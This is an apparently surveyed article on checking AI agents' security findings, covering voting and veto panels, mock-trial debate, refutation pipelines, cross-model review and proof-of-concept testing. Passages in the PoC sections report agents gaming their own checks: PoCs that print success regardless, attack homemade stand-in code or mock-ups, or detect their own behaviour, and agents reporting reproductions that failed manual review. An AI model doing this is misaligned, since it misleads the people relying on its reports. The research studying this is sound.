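Unanimous approval by ten agents looks like strong evidence for a finding, but it is weak evidence if all ten make the same mistake. Developers try to make extra checkers more useful by giving them different instructions, different information or a different underlying model. Five designs are common, and a tool can combine them:

- In a majority vote, several checkers judge a finding separately, and the tool keeps it if more than half accept it. A veto is stricter, because a few rejections are enough to remove the finding.
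- In a debate, agents read and answer each other's arguments before one of them decides. Microsoft's MDASH has a debate stage.
- A mock trial is a debate with fixed roles. A prosecutor accuses the code, a defender answers, and another agent gives the verdict.
- Refuters have only one job, which is to disprove the finding.
- In cross-model review, the checker is a model from a different family or developer.

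### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose that three reviewers each accept a false finding 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three accept it only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from a belief that all three share, such as an outdated rule about a library function. Then 10% of false findings fool all three at once. To keep each reviewer's error rate at 20%, each must also accept one in nine of the other false findings, this time independently. The probability that all three accept a false finding is now

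0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

That is almost 13 times the figure for independent errors, and adding more reviewers who share the belief can't bring it below 10%. A majority vote is less affected by shared errors, but it is a weaker filter even when errors are independent. It keeps 10.4% of false findings in that case and 13.1% if half of the errors are shared.

Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even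 when they came from different companies.

These percentages don't translate directly into the example, because a check of a finding has only two possible answers, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. The example depends on how often they are wrong about the same finding. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine models and found an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors. The correlation in the example with three reviewers is 0.44, so the assumption that half of the errors are shared is fairly realistic, at least for such a panel. By the formula for correlated votes, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The items had labels such as "contradiction" and were not bug reports, so the correlation may be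 different for findings about code.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

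### Vetoes and stricter votes

If most judges are too lenient, letting a minority veto a finding should work better than a majority vote. Jain and colleagues tested this on feedback on students' programs, using their 14 judges, most of which had individually rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four rejections were enough for a veto, the panel rejected 30.9% and still kept 95.5% of the valid feedback.

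This is a small gain for so many judges. Applied to 20 real findings and 80 false ones, the veto would leave about 19 real and 55 false, raising precision from 20% to 26%. The threshold of four was chosen with the help of human labels, so it may work less well on new data.

In this study, a regression that estimates each judge's leniency from some human-labelled feedback reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points, from 2.8 with a minority veto. Agarwal wrongly attributes this twofold improvement to the veto, citing the study as showing that the veto beat a 14-model ensemble by a factor of two. The regression can't replace a filter, because it estimates what share of a model's feedback is valid overall without identifying which items are wrong.

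Stricter votes also lose real vulnerabilities. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), a group of models reported a flaw only if at least six of them agreed. The group raised fewer false alarms on patched code, but most of the individual models were better at detecting vulnerabilities. Only a few scattered models gave the right answer for one flaw, CVE-2009-0747, so the vote discarded it. The scans in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities in one codebase, across 24 configurations of models and agent software. Requiring two models to find each vulnerability separately would have discarded 14.3% of these, each found by only one model.

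In some systems, changing the voting rule mainly changes how often the system flags code. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested MultiVer, which combines the verdicts of several agents, on vulnerable code and its fixed versions. MultiVer flagged 82 of 100 vulnerable samples and 86 of 102 fixed ones. With a weighted vote, it flagged far fewer samples, but it still flagged vulnerable and fixed code at similar rates (37.7% and 35.3%).

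There is also evidence in favour of voting. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched records of computer activity for traces of an attack, and a majority rarely made the same false claim. A majority vote would have removed all 37 false positives in one set, because a single model produced 36 of them and two models shared the other.

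The task may explain the difference. A model that searches a large body of data can go wrong in many ways, so two models will seldom invent the same false claim. Models that check an existing finding all start from the same claim and can all accept the same plausible but wrong argument. If so, agreement between models that found a fault separately is better evidence than agreement between models that only confirmed it. Agreement between separate searches is still not proof, since all 25 scans of one project in Snyk's test reported the same false SQL injection.

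### VulTrial's mock court

Widyasari, Ang and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Trial Begin*, present VulTrial, which tries a piece of code in a mock court with four agents:

1. The security researcher acts as prosecutor. It lists all potential vulnerabilities in a function, with the reason for each and its possible impact.
2. The code author acts as defender. It receives the list and must either refute each claim or propose a fix for it.
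3. The moderator writes a neutral summary of both sides.
4. The review board acts as jury. It sees the code, both sides' arguments and the summary. It decides whether each claim is valid, partially valid or invalid, how severe it is and what to do about it.

VulTrial flags a function only if the board considers at least one claim valid, highly severe and in need of an immediate fix.

The researchers tested it on 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable function and a very similar harmless one. Their main measure was the share of pairs in which the system judged both functions correctly. With GPT-4o, VulTrial scored 18.6% and a single agent scored 9.2%, which the paper describes as an improvement of 102%. The published outcomes also make it possible to calculate how many functions of each kind the systems flagged:

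| System, all with GPT-4o | Both functions right | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 9.2% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| GPTLens (auditors and a critic) | 10.1% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| VulTrial | 18.6% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| VulTrial, moderator with extra training | 22.1% | 57.5% | 47.1% |
| The same, without the code author | 14.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| The same as the fourth row, with three rounds of debate | 18.6% | 63.2% | 56.1% |

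VulTrial flagged about three times as many vulnerable functions as the single agent, but also about three times as many harmless ones. Half the functions in the test set were vulnerable, and precision was about 53% for both systems. The mock court therefore finds more vulnerabilities, but its warnings deserve no more trust than the single agent's. It does distinguish vulnerable functions from harmless ones slightly better, since the gap between the last two columns is 7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the single agent.

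In the version with the trained moderator, removing the code author, who defends the code, raised the share of harmless functions flagged from 47% to 74%. But the defence also led the board to drop many correct accusations, reducing the share of vulnerable functions flagged from 78% to 57%.

Further rounds of debate made the results worse. The code author became more willing to concede, proposing 1.7 fixes per refutation after one round and 3 after three rounds. The prosecutor also sometimes dropped claims that the author had disputed, but overall the system flagged more harmless functions. Agents that keep answering each other may move towards agreement whether or not the agreed answer is right.

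The paper also reports that performance collapsed without the moderator, but all four figures for this test match those for an unrelated configuration in another table, so one set may be a copying error. GPT-4o is also several generations old. The agents saw only one function, so the defender couldn't look up its callers, which would provide the best argument against many false findings.

### Refute-or-Promote, stage by stage

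In Refute-or-Promote, Agarwal treats candidate findings more harshly by instructing some agents to try to disprove them rather than give a balanced verdict. The procedure grew out of a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries, compilers and the C++ standard.

The search for candidates comes first. At least three "hunter" agents work on separate parts of the project, and each gets different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of recently edited code. For every candidate, the hunter must explain why it might not be exploitable. The candidate then goes through four stages:

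| Stage | Who examines the candidate | What they see | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues for it and two against | The two opponents see only the claim | A refutation based on the code, or the lack of a plausible attack |
| B | Two agents argue for it and three against | On each side, one agent sees a full summary of the case and one starts without it; the third opponent, a stronger model, gets a selective summary | The arguments against it, if the coordinating agent finds them stronger |
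| C | Agents that run tests | The candidate and the software itself | A test that contradicts the claim |
| D | One or more models from another family | A short summary and the places where an attack could enter the code | A refutation of the whole finding; a partial one sends it back to an earlier stage |

The agents see different information because an opposing agent that has read the argument for a finding can challenge its details but may also accept its assumptions. An agent that sees only the claim has to work out from the code whether it is true. Agarwal treats disagreement from such an agent as more informative than agreement among agents that have all read the same summary.

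Stage C also reassesses severity, and the agents lowered the severity score in 8 of 9 measured cases. A candidate with a strong argument but no successful test can continue to Stage D with a warning. Before disclosure, a person reviews the remaining candidates and can overrule the agents.

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal sorted these rejections into the four stages afterwards, because most of the campaigns ran while the procedure was still changing. Two later campaigns, on the colour-management library lcms2 and the encryption library wolfSSL, applied the finished procedure more consistently. In those two, the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%, 95% confidence interval about 65% to 94%).

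The figures for individual stages are rough. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and Stage B about 42% of those remaining, or about 134 in total. That leaves almost no rejections for Stages C and D, although the paper attributes about five to Stage D alone. Some campaigns added new candidates along the way, so the totals don't describe a single group passing through all four stages.

The best evidence on the surviving candidates is how outsiders responded to them. The paper lists four CVEs and eight merged security-related fixes without a CVE. If all twelve came from the roughly 36 survivors, outsiders had accepted about a third of them, and some others were still under review. The paper's headline total of "36+ outcomes" is a different count, since it includes more than 20 defects in technical specifications and three compiler bugs.

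### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

The most instructive case comes from the first OpenSSL campaign, before the procedure required a test. It involved the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format for encrypted messages. The sender encrypts the message with a random content key, pads that key in a fixed format, and encrypts the padded key with the recipient's public key. In a Bleichenbacher attack, the attacker sends many altered versions of the encrypted key. If the recipient's software visibly reacts differently to valid and invalid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the content key.

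The agents reported that OpenSSL had this weakness and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10. They reasoned that valid padding yields the real content key, so the message decrypts properly, whereas invalid padding causes a failure that the attacker can see. All ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the finding, including one from a stronger model tier that acted as arbiter.

Their reasoning holds only for the original encrypted key. When an altered version has valid padding, it produces a wrong content key. The message then fails its built-in integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid, so the attacker learns nothing. A session with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding.

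The paper is inconsistent about how many agents wrongly endorsed the flaw. According to the introduction and conclusion, all of the more than 80 agents in the campaign did. The detailed account describes only ten dedicated reviewers as confirming it, so ten is the safer number.

The reviewers apparently shared one assumption about the code, like the three reviewers in the voting example. Telling reviewers to attack the finding didn't help either. According to the introduction, dedicated adversarial reviewers were among those who endorsed it. Agarwal partly blames a habit carried over from reviewing the C++ standard, where agents can only reason about text. OpenSSL can be compiled and tested, but nobody had required the agents to compile or test it. After this failure, Agarwal made the test in Stage C compulsory.

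### The lcms2 flaw that every agent rejected

Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, one candidate was an integer overflow in the function `CubeSize()`, where a size calculation produces a number too large for its variable. In the fourth round, every reviewer voted against reporting it. They believed an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver one.

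Another agent was then given a different task, to search through combinations of the function's parameters, and it found a file of only 4.8 KB that triggered the overflow. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254, rated Medium. The reviewers had seen the overflow but accepted an estimate of the file size, and nobody had tried to find a smaller file. The case stayed closed until a human decided to reopen it.

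Agarwal did not measure recall, so the number of other real flaws among the roughly 135 rejected candidates is unknown. An agent told to refute a candidate has no reason to look for a smaller file. Agarwal suggests sending unanimously rejected candidates to a new agent told to confirm them, but did not test this.

Another limit is that one expert ran the whole project, chose the targets and sometimes overruled the agents. There was also no ablation (removing one part of a system at a time to see its effect), so the contribution of each stage is unknown. Agarwal contrasts the first OpenSSL campaign, where more than 80 agents produced no CVEs, with work on the file-system library libfuse, where about 15 agents produced two. But libfuse may have had more flaws that were easy to find. The two unanimous errors are good evidence that agreement is unreliable, but the procedure's overall success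 is only suggestive evidence that it works.

### Reviewers from another model family

Stage D assumes that models from different families share fewer mistakes than models from the same family. In the libfuse campaign, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude models had approved. It also found three bugs that the Claude models had missed. But a second review often finds something new, whichever model does it.

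*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a comparison in which models from two families reviewed the same code change, and each made findings that the other did not. The paper warns against attributing the different findings to model family, because only one of the models could run code, one used almost twice as many tokens as the other, and nobody had measured how much two reviews by the same model would differ.

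*When Does a Second Model Help?* includes that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 artifacts with planted errors, and Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed them. When Claude did both reviews, 52% of the planted errors found by either review were found by both, compared with 37–46% when two different models did the reviews. Together, one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of all the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7% (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

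The mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain from mixing models may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the test, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment measured how many errors the reviewers found, so it provides little evidence of how well they reject false findings.

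*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives a stronger reason to care about who reviews whom. One model wrote a program, another reviewed and revised it, and tests showed whether the final version worked:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
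| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Both reviewers improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but Claude's drafts did significantly worse with GPT-5.5's review than with no review. A reviewer that breaks a working program may have been trying to fix a nonexistent fault, so the last column probably gives a rough indication of false findings. Claude was the stronger writer in this test, and a weaker reviewer from another family seems to do more harm than good. The sample was too small to show a significant difference between the two mixed pairings.

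Newer models are not reliably better at this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, each reviewed 2,180 programs. Half of the programs were wrong because they relied on a false assumption, and each wrong program was paired with a correct one by the same author. The lenient reviewers, including all the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs. The strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct programs. The reviewers judged both programs correctly in only 4–19% of pairs.

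Replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one would thus have changed the kind of errors more than their number. This result applies to reviewers with the information this experiment gave them, and an agent that could investigate the assumption might do much better. Still, anyone adding a model from another family to a pipeline should first measure how many real and false findings it accepts, because neither number can be inferred from the fact that a different developer made the model.

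### Filtering the warnings of static analysers

The most detailed data on LLM checkers come from a related task, deciding whether a static analyser's warning is real. These experiments measure both how many false alarms a checker removes and how many real faults it wrongly dismisses.

*Sifting the Noise* tested three agent programs, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with three models. The main test used 2,740 small Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, about half of them vulnerable. At least one of four static analysers had flagged 98.3% of the sound programs. After the models had checked the warnings, these shares of the sound programs were still flagged:

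| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

The best combination, Claude with SWE-agent, removed about 94% of the false alarms. But on the vulnerable programs, it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It dismissed no more than 2.4% of the command, SQL and other injection flaws that the paper lists, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. The agent can check for an injection flaw by tracing data through the code, but judging whether an algorithm is too weak takes outside knowledge, and the agent often dismissed such warnings as advice on good practice. A team could let this agent close injection warnings automatically and still send the cryptographic ones to a person.

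DeepSeek did slightly worse as an agent than with a single prompt. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a warning when it had only the prompt, but called the program vulnerable when it worked through SWE-agent. It had stopped checking the warning and started looking for other problems. One warning, for example, was about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The program safely encoded its output, but the agent still declared it vulnerable because of an exposed error message, missing cookie settings and an unhandled exception.

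The researchers also tried the agents on 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects, of which they judged 31 false and 19 real. The following counts come from the published percentages. The totals vary slightly, apparently because some runs gave no verdict:

| Model and method | False alarms removed | Real faults lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 25 of 28 (89%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |
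| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 (77%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 (68%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 21 of 31 (68%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 (39%) | 0 of 19 |

The paper's abstract highlights the 93% in the top row, but the same combination discarded two-thirds of the real faults, which would make it a dangerous filter. Claude with OpenHands removed fewer false alarms but lost only two real faults. The sample is small and one researcher assigned most of the labels, so the exact ranking of the combinations may not hold elsewhere.

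On a third set, 50 warnings about recent C and C++ code, Claude with SWE-agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only 1 of 28 real faults. With a single prompt, it removed 8 false alarms, even when the prompt contained all the files the agent had opened. This suggests that the agent benefits from searching step by step and not only from seeing more code. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were warnings about unused variables, which an agent can refute by searching for a later use, so the result may not carry over to harder warnings.

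Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested similar filters at the technology company Tencent. They used 433 warnings from the company's own analyser about null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero. Developers and reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. The ranges cover four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4:

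| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Prompt with examples | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 75–88% |

LLM4SA gives the model the warning and a lot of surrounding code. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the path from the source of a value to the suspected fault. An agent then checks whether the program can ever satisfy all of them. With Claude, LLM4PFA kept about 20 of the 328 false alarms and discarded about 13 of the 105 real bugs. With GPT-4o, it kept only about 7 false alarms but discarded 26 real bugs.

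The method mattered far more than the model. With a basic prompt, Claude removed only 26% of the false alarms. Du and colleagues describe LLM4PFA's recall of real bugs as high, but note that it falls short of the 90% companies expect, so some human review remains necessary. They attribute part of the good result to the analyser, because most of its warnings concern short pieces of code. The warnings that every method got wrong were in functions about 96 lines longer than average.

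These results may overstate how well LLMs check findings from other LLMs. Agarwal points out that a static analyser produces its warnings from fixed rules, whereas a model that checks another model's finding may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

Developers can also correct a static analyser's rule so that it stops producing a false alarm. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) examined 500 false alarms from ten CodeQL queries and rewrote the queries to recognise the safe patterns behind them. The new queries removed 409 of the 500 false alarms (82%) and still detected 7 of 8 known vulnerabilities. But they removed only 15.8% of all the original queries' results, because many safe patterns are specific to one project. Coding agents could adapt the new queries to another project in 56% and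 62% of attempts, depending on the agent, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts when they had to write the change without an example. Developers can inspect a corrected query and run it again without further LLM calls, unlike a model's verdict on a single warning.

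## Checking findings by running the code

The most direct way to check a claim that a program misbehaves is to run the program and try to trigger the problem. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is or how many reviewers believe it. One test showed that the OpenSSL flaw ten agents had endorsed did not exist. But somebody has to write the test and interpret its result, and a model can get either wrong.

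### A worked example

Suppose that a settings parser copies the name before the equals sign into an 8-byte buffer:

```c
/* "colour=blue" -> "colour" */
void read_key(const char *line, char key[8])
{
    size_t i = 0;
    while (i < 8 && line[i] != '\0' && line[i] != '=') {
        key[i] = line[i];
        i++;
    }
    key[i] = '\0';
}
```

C marks the end of a text with a zero byte. A reviewer reports that a name of eight or more letters leaves no room for it, so the last line writes one byte past the end of the buffer. The check goes as follows:

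1. Build the parser with AddressSanitizer, a crash detector that compilers can add to C programs. It stops the program when the program touches memory outside a buffer or memory it has already released. Without it, the test might seem to run normally, because the stray byte could land in unused space.
2. Write a PoC that passes in a name of exactly eight letters:

```c
char *key = malloc(8);
read_key("language=en", key);
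free(key);
```

3. Run it in a fresh container without internet access. A working PoC can do damage, and files left over from an earlier run can make a failed one look successful.
4. Read the output. AddressSanitizer should report a one-byte write just past an 8-byte buffer, in `read_key`. A different crash doesn't confirm the report.
5. Repeat the run with the harmless input `colour=blue`, which should cause no error.
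6. Change `i < 8` to `i < 7` and run the PoC again. The error should disappear, and the parser's ordinary tests should still pass. (A "fix" that made `read_key` do nothing would also remove the error.)

If the fault produces a wrong answer rather than a crash, the test uses an assertion instead of AddressSanitizer. For a parser that dropped the last letter of each name, the test would assert that parsing `colour=blue` gives the name `colour`.

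These steps show that the function is faulty, but not that a user can trigger the fault, because the rest of the program might reject long names before calling `read_key`. A stronger PoC would put `language=en` in a settings file and start the real program.

### Repeating the test on fixed code

Many PoCs that seem to work also signal success when the code is patched or the input is harmless. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) re-ran the reproductions of 102 known vulnerabilities that accompany a 2025 study of LLM-based validation. Of 30 apparently successful reproductions with results on a patched version, 20 produced the same crash or other sign of success there. Of 19 tried with harmless input, 7 still reported success. Only two cases passed every check.

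One of the failures concerned CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in how OpenSSL handles a malformed part of a connection request. The PoC passed a null pointer directly to an OpenSSL function instead of sending such a request. That call crashes any version of the library, and a comment in the code describes the PoC as simulating the vulnerability.

The 20 failures probably include some valid PoCs, because a few of the "patched" systems came from old package archives that don't contain the fix. In 58 of the 102 cases, the script also names a different vulnerability from the one it should reproduce, so the patch may have repaired something else. All the results come from a single collection.

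Some benchmarks now require testing a proof of concept (PoC) on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) accepts a PoC only if it crashes the vulnerable version and no longer works on the fixed one. A newly discovered flaw has no official fix, so whoever checks it has to write one.

### AnyPoC: from a written report to a test

AnyPoC, the system that Zhao and colleagues developed, turns written bug reports from any source into tests. Three agents handle each report in turn:

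- The analyser compares the report's claims with the code and documentation, and rejects reports that are clearly false. For the others, it describes how the bug works and what evidence would demonstrate it.
- The generator writes a PoC and debugs it until it triggers the bug. A second prompt then tells it to run the finished PoC again and save the logs, because generators sometimes stopped without running it properly. The generator may also give up.
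- The checker gets the report, the PoC and the logs, but not the generator's reasoning. It decides what signal the bug should produce, copies the PoC into a fresh workspace and runs it there. Its instructions are to trust its own run over the generator's logs.

The checker also rejects PoCs that depend on unrealistic settings. In one case, the reported bug was a possible overflow when a program shortened a 64-bit number to 32 bits. The checker decided that a sanitizer for undefined behaviour should raise an error if the overflow were real. It ran the PoC in several ways, got no error and rejected it.

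Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on 192 reports about seven large programs, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Half of the reports were true. The researchers judged every PoC by hand, and rejected any that only imitated the program or that relied on internal functions when a public route existed. They ran AnyPoC on top of two coding agents and also tested each agent alone:

| System | True reports given a valid PoC | False reports rejected | Share of PoCs that were valid | Cost per report |
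|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 4 of 96 | 23% | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 of 96 | 82 of 96 | 76% | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 28% | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 of 96 | 92 of 96 | 91% | $2.61 |

The ordinary agents could also answer that no PoC was possible, but rarely did. Spending more on them didn't solve the problem. Running Claude Code twice per report cost almost as much as AnyPoC and produced valid PoCs for 56 reports, but left people with 366 PoCs to examine instead of 82. The models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are now several generations old.

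The researchers took half of the test set's false reports from those AnyPoC had already rejected, which could favour it, but the results were similar for both halves. The two versions of AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 false reports from the projects' own bug trackers, and 42 and 45 of those AnyPoC had rejected earlier.

The gap is larger for true reports. AnyPoC produced valid PoCs for 38 and 35 of the 48 true reports from the researchers' LLM bug finder, but for only 24 and 26 of the 48 from bug trackers. The first group may be easier because AnyPoC had helped the researchers identify those bugs. For other people's reports, about half is therefore a better guess at the success rate than the overall two-thirds.

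Much of AnyPoC's filtering happens before it runs any PoC. On average, the analyser rejected 72% of the false reports that AnyPoC caught, the generator 21% and the checker 7%. The later agents might have caught many of the same reports, but checking the facts first takes less work than trying to reproduce a bug that doesn't exist.

In a larger campaign, AnyPoC and three researchers reduced roughly 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs in 12 programs. Developers have confirmed 108 of these, fixed 92, and adopted 46 of the PoCs as permanent tests. Some of the bugs cause neither a crash nor a wrong result. For example, Firefox always fell back to a slow method when converting the text `"2147483648"` to a negative number. The PoC timed 200,000 conversions, which took 165 milliseconds instead of 5.

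### InfraScope: checking variants of known flaws

AnyPoC's checker still reads the report it is testing. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a report can bias a model that judges it, and that the model can't easily recognise an invented claim without checking the target's code. They don't test this argument, but it fits Shahriar and colleagues' finding that most models move towards an earlier verdict.

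The InfraScope system takes a published vulnerability and looks for the same flaw in similar projects. For example, LLaMA-Factory, a tool for training models, loaded add-on files in an unsafe way, so a malicious file could run commands on the machine. InfraScope found a similar flaw in another training tool, ms-swift, although the file takes a different route through the code there.

A verification agent then tries to trace a path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. It classifies the finding as exploitable, exploitable only under stated conditions, a risky library that the project doesn't expose, or not exploitable. If it considers the flaw exploitable and can set up the project safely, it writes a minimal proof-of-concept exploit and runs it in an isolated container. It retries after problems such as missing dependencies, and records whether the attack reaches the suspect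 code. If it can't run the exploit, it lists the unresolved conditions in its report.

The agent starts from the candidate report, so the first part of this process has the weakness that Dong and colleagues describe. Only running the code provides evidence that doesn't come from a model's reading.

InfraScope reported 31 findings in a test on 20 projects, and the researchers judged 24 (77%) to be true. Claude Code reported 64, of which 25 (39%) were true. Each tool found a little over a third of the 69 vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed from all the tools' findings. The researchers didn't test InfraScope without the proof-of-concept (PoC) stage, so its better precision may come partly from its narrower search.

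In most of InfraScope's seven false positives, the dangerous operation did run. IsaacSim, a robot simulator, has a notebook that is meant to execute whatever code the user enters. In Model-Optimizer, the operator had chosen the suspicious files, and the project trusts its operator. Running the code confirmed what these programs do, but not whether they are supposed to do it.

### Tests that create their own evidence

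A PoC can also detect its own behaviour. In Agarwal's campaign on wolfSSL, a PoC meant to reveal a leak in the library instead detected its own computation of a nonce, a number that a cryptographic operation should use only once. Agarwal then added a rule that PoCs must measure the target's behaviour and not their own.

A test for leaked secrets can easily report a leak that the test itself created. Suppose a test searches the computer's memory for a key that a library should have erased. The test needs its own copy of the key to search for it, and may find that copy. A simple control is to remove the call to the library and run the test again. If the test still reports a leak, it is finding its own copy of the key.

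If the proof of concept for `read_key` had allocated 7 bytes instead of 8, it would have caused an overflow itself, and the error would have persisted after the fix.

LLMs sometimes write PoCs that don't involve the vulnerable code at all. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *PoC-Gym*, asked three models for PoCs for 20 known Java vulnerabilities. A PoC had to finish normally and print a success marker, and in most runs it also had to reach a line that static analysis had identified. In 116 of 338 runs the PoC passed these checks, but in only 65 did it reach the vulnerable code. The other 51 failed in several ways:

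- In one PoC, the model wrote its own unsafe program for unpacking archives and attacked that instead of the library.
- Another printed a success message whether or not the attack had worked.
- A third created the expected file by using the library as its developers intended, without any attack.

Even the 65 may include failures, because a program can run vulnerable code without triggering the fault. The models in this test (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b) date from 2025, and newer ones may cheat less. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes a similar problem in another system, where agents reported 499 successful reproductions of known vulnerabilities, of which 187 failed a manual check. In 94 of those, the agents had used a mock-up of the software, although in 42 cases the real software wasn't available.

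Repeating the test on fixed code would expose many of these PoCs as invalid. For example, a homemade archive program stays vulnerable no matter which version of the library is installed.

### Crashes that no user can cause

A crash inside the real library can still be caused by a mistake in the test. Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something fails. To fuzz a library, testers need a harness, a small program that passes each input to the library's functions. If the harness skips a required set-up step or releases memory too early, the library may crash on harmless input.

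LLMs can now write fuzzing harnesses in large numbers, but they often make mistakes that cause false crashes. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that one system's harnesses exposed 15 real bugs in 11 projects but also caused 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes occurred because the harness called an internal function before the library was ready for it.

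Testers can avoid most of these errors by checking the harness before they trust its crashes. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) require that a harness contain no bugs of its own, call functions in a valid order, respect the library's security boundary and target code that matters for security. A harness respects the boundary only if its crashes can also be reproduced through public functions. Their agent writes inputs designed to expose errors in its own harnesses, and these checks intercepted 44 false crashes.

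Sheng and colleagues sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 4.8%, but 11 reports were still undecided. Among the 31 decided reports, the rate is 6.5%.

Even a carefully reproduced crash doesn't by itself show that an attacker can reach the fault in the finished program. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) acknowledges this limitation for its 187 memory-safety findings, each reproduced as a crash under AddressSanitizer and again on a hardened build of the software.

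A crash that users can cause may still pose no security risk. For example, a working proof of concept wouldn't have changed curl's verdicts on most of OSS-Scanner's reports, because the maintainers agreed that the bugs existed but didn't consider them vulnerabilities.

### When a fault doesn't appear

A failed PoC is much weaker evidence against a finding than a successful one is for it. The agent may have used the wrong input, a build without the relevant feature or a machine where the fault never occurs. The lcms2 overflow, for example, seemed impractical to trigger until an agent searched for a smaller file.

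AnyPoC with Codex gave up on or rejected 33 of the 96 true reports and 92 of the 96 false ones. At those rates, it would pass about 13 of 20 real findings and 3 of 80 false ones, a precision of about 80%. The roughly 84 findings it filtered out would include about 7 real bugs, or 8%. A team with plenty of other bugs to fix might ignore those 84, but should label them "not reproduced" instead of "false".

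Sometimes the fault occurs but the test doesn't detect it. In one of Chen's cases, the PoC exploited Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, but the test reported failure because it looked for a file that the attack never created. Across the 30 cases with results on a patched version, the tests' success messages missed 4 of the 10 signals that were specific to the vulnerability.

A bad harness can also hide faults. When Sheng and colleagues repaired existing harnesses, they exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES cipher code for more than 25 years.

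### Which faults are easy to test

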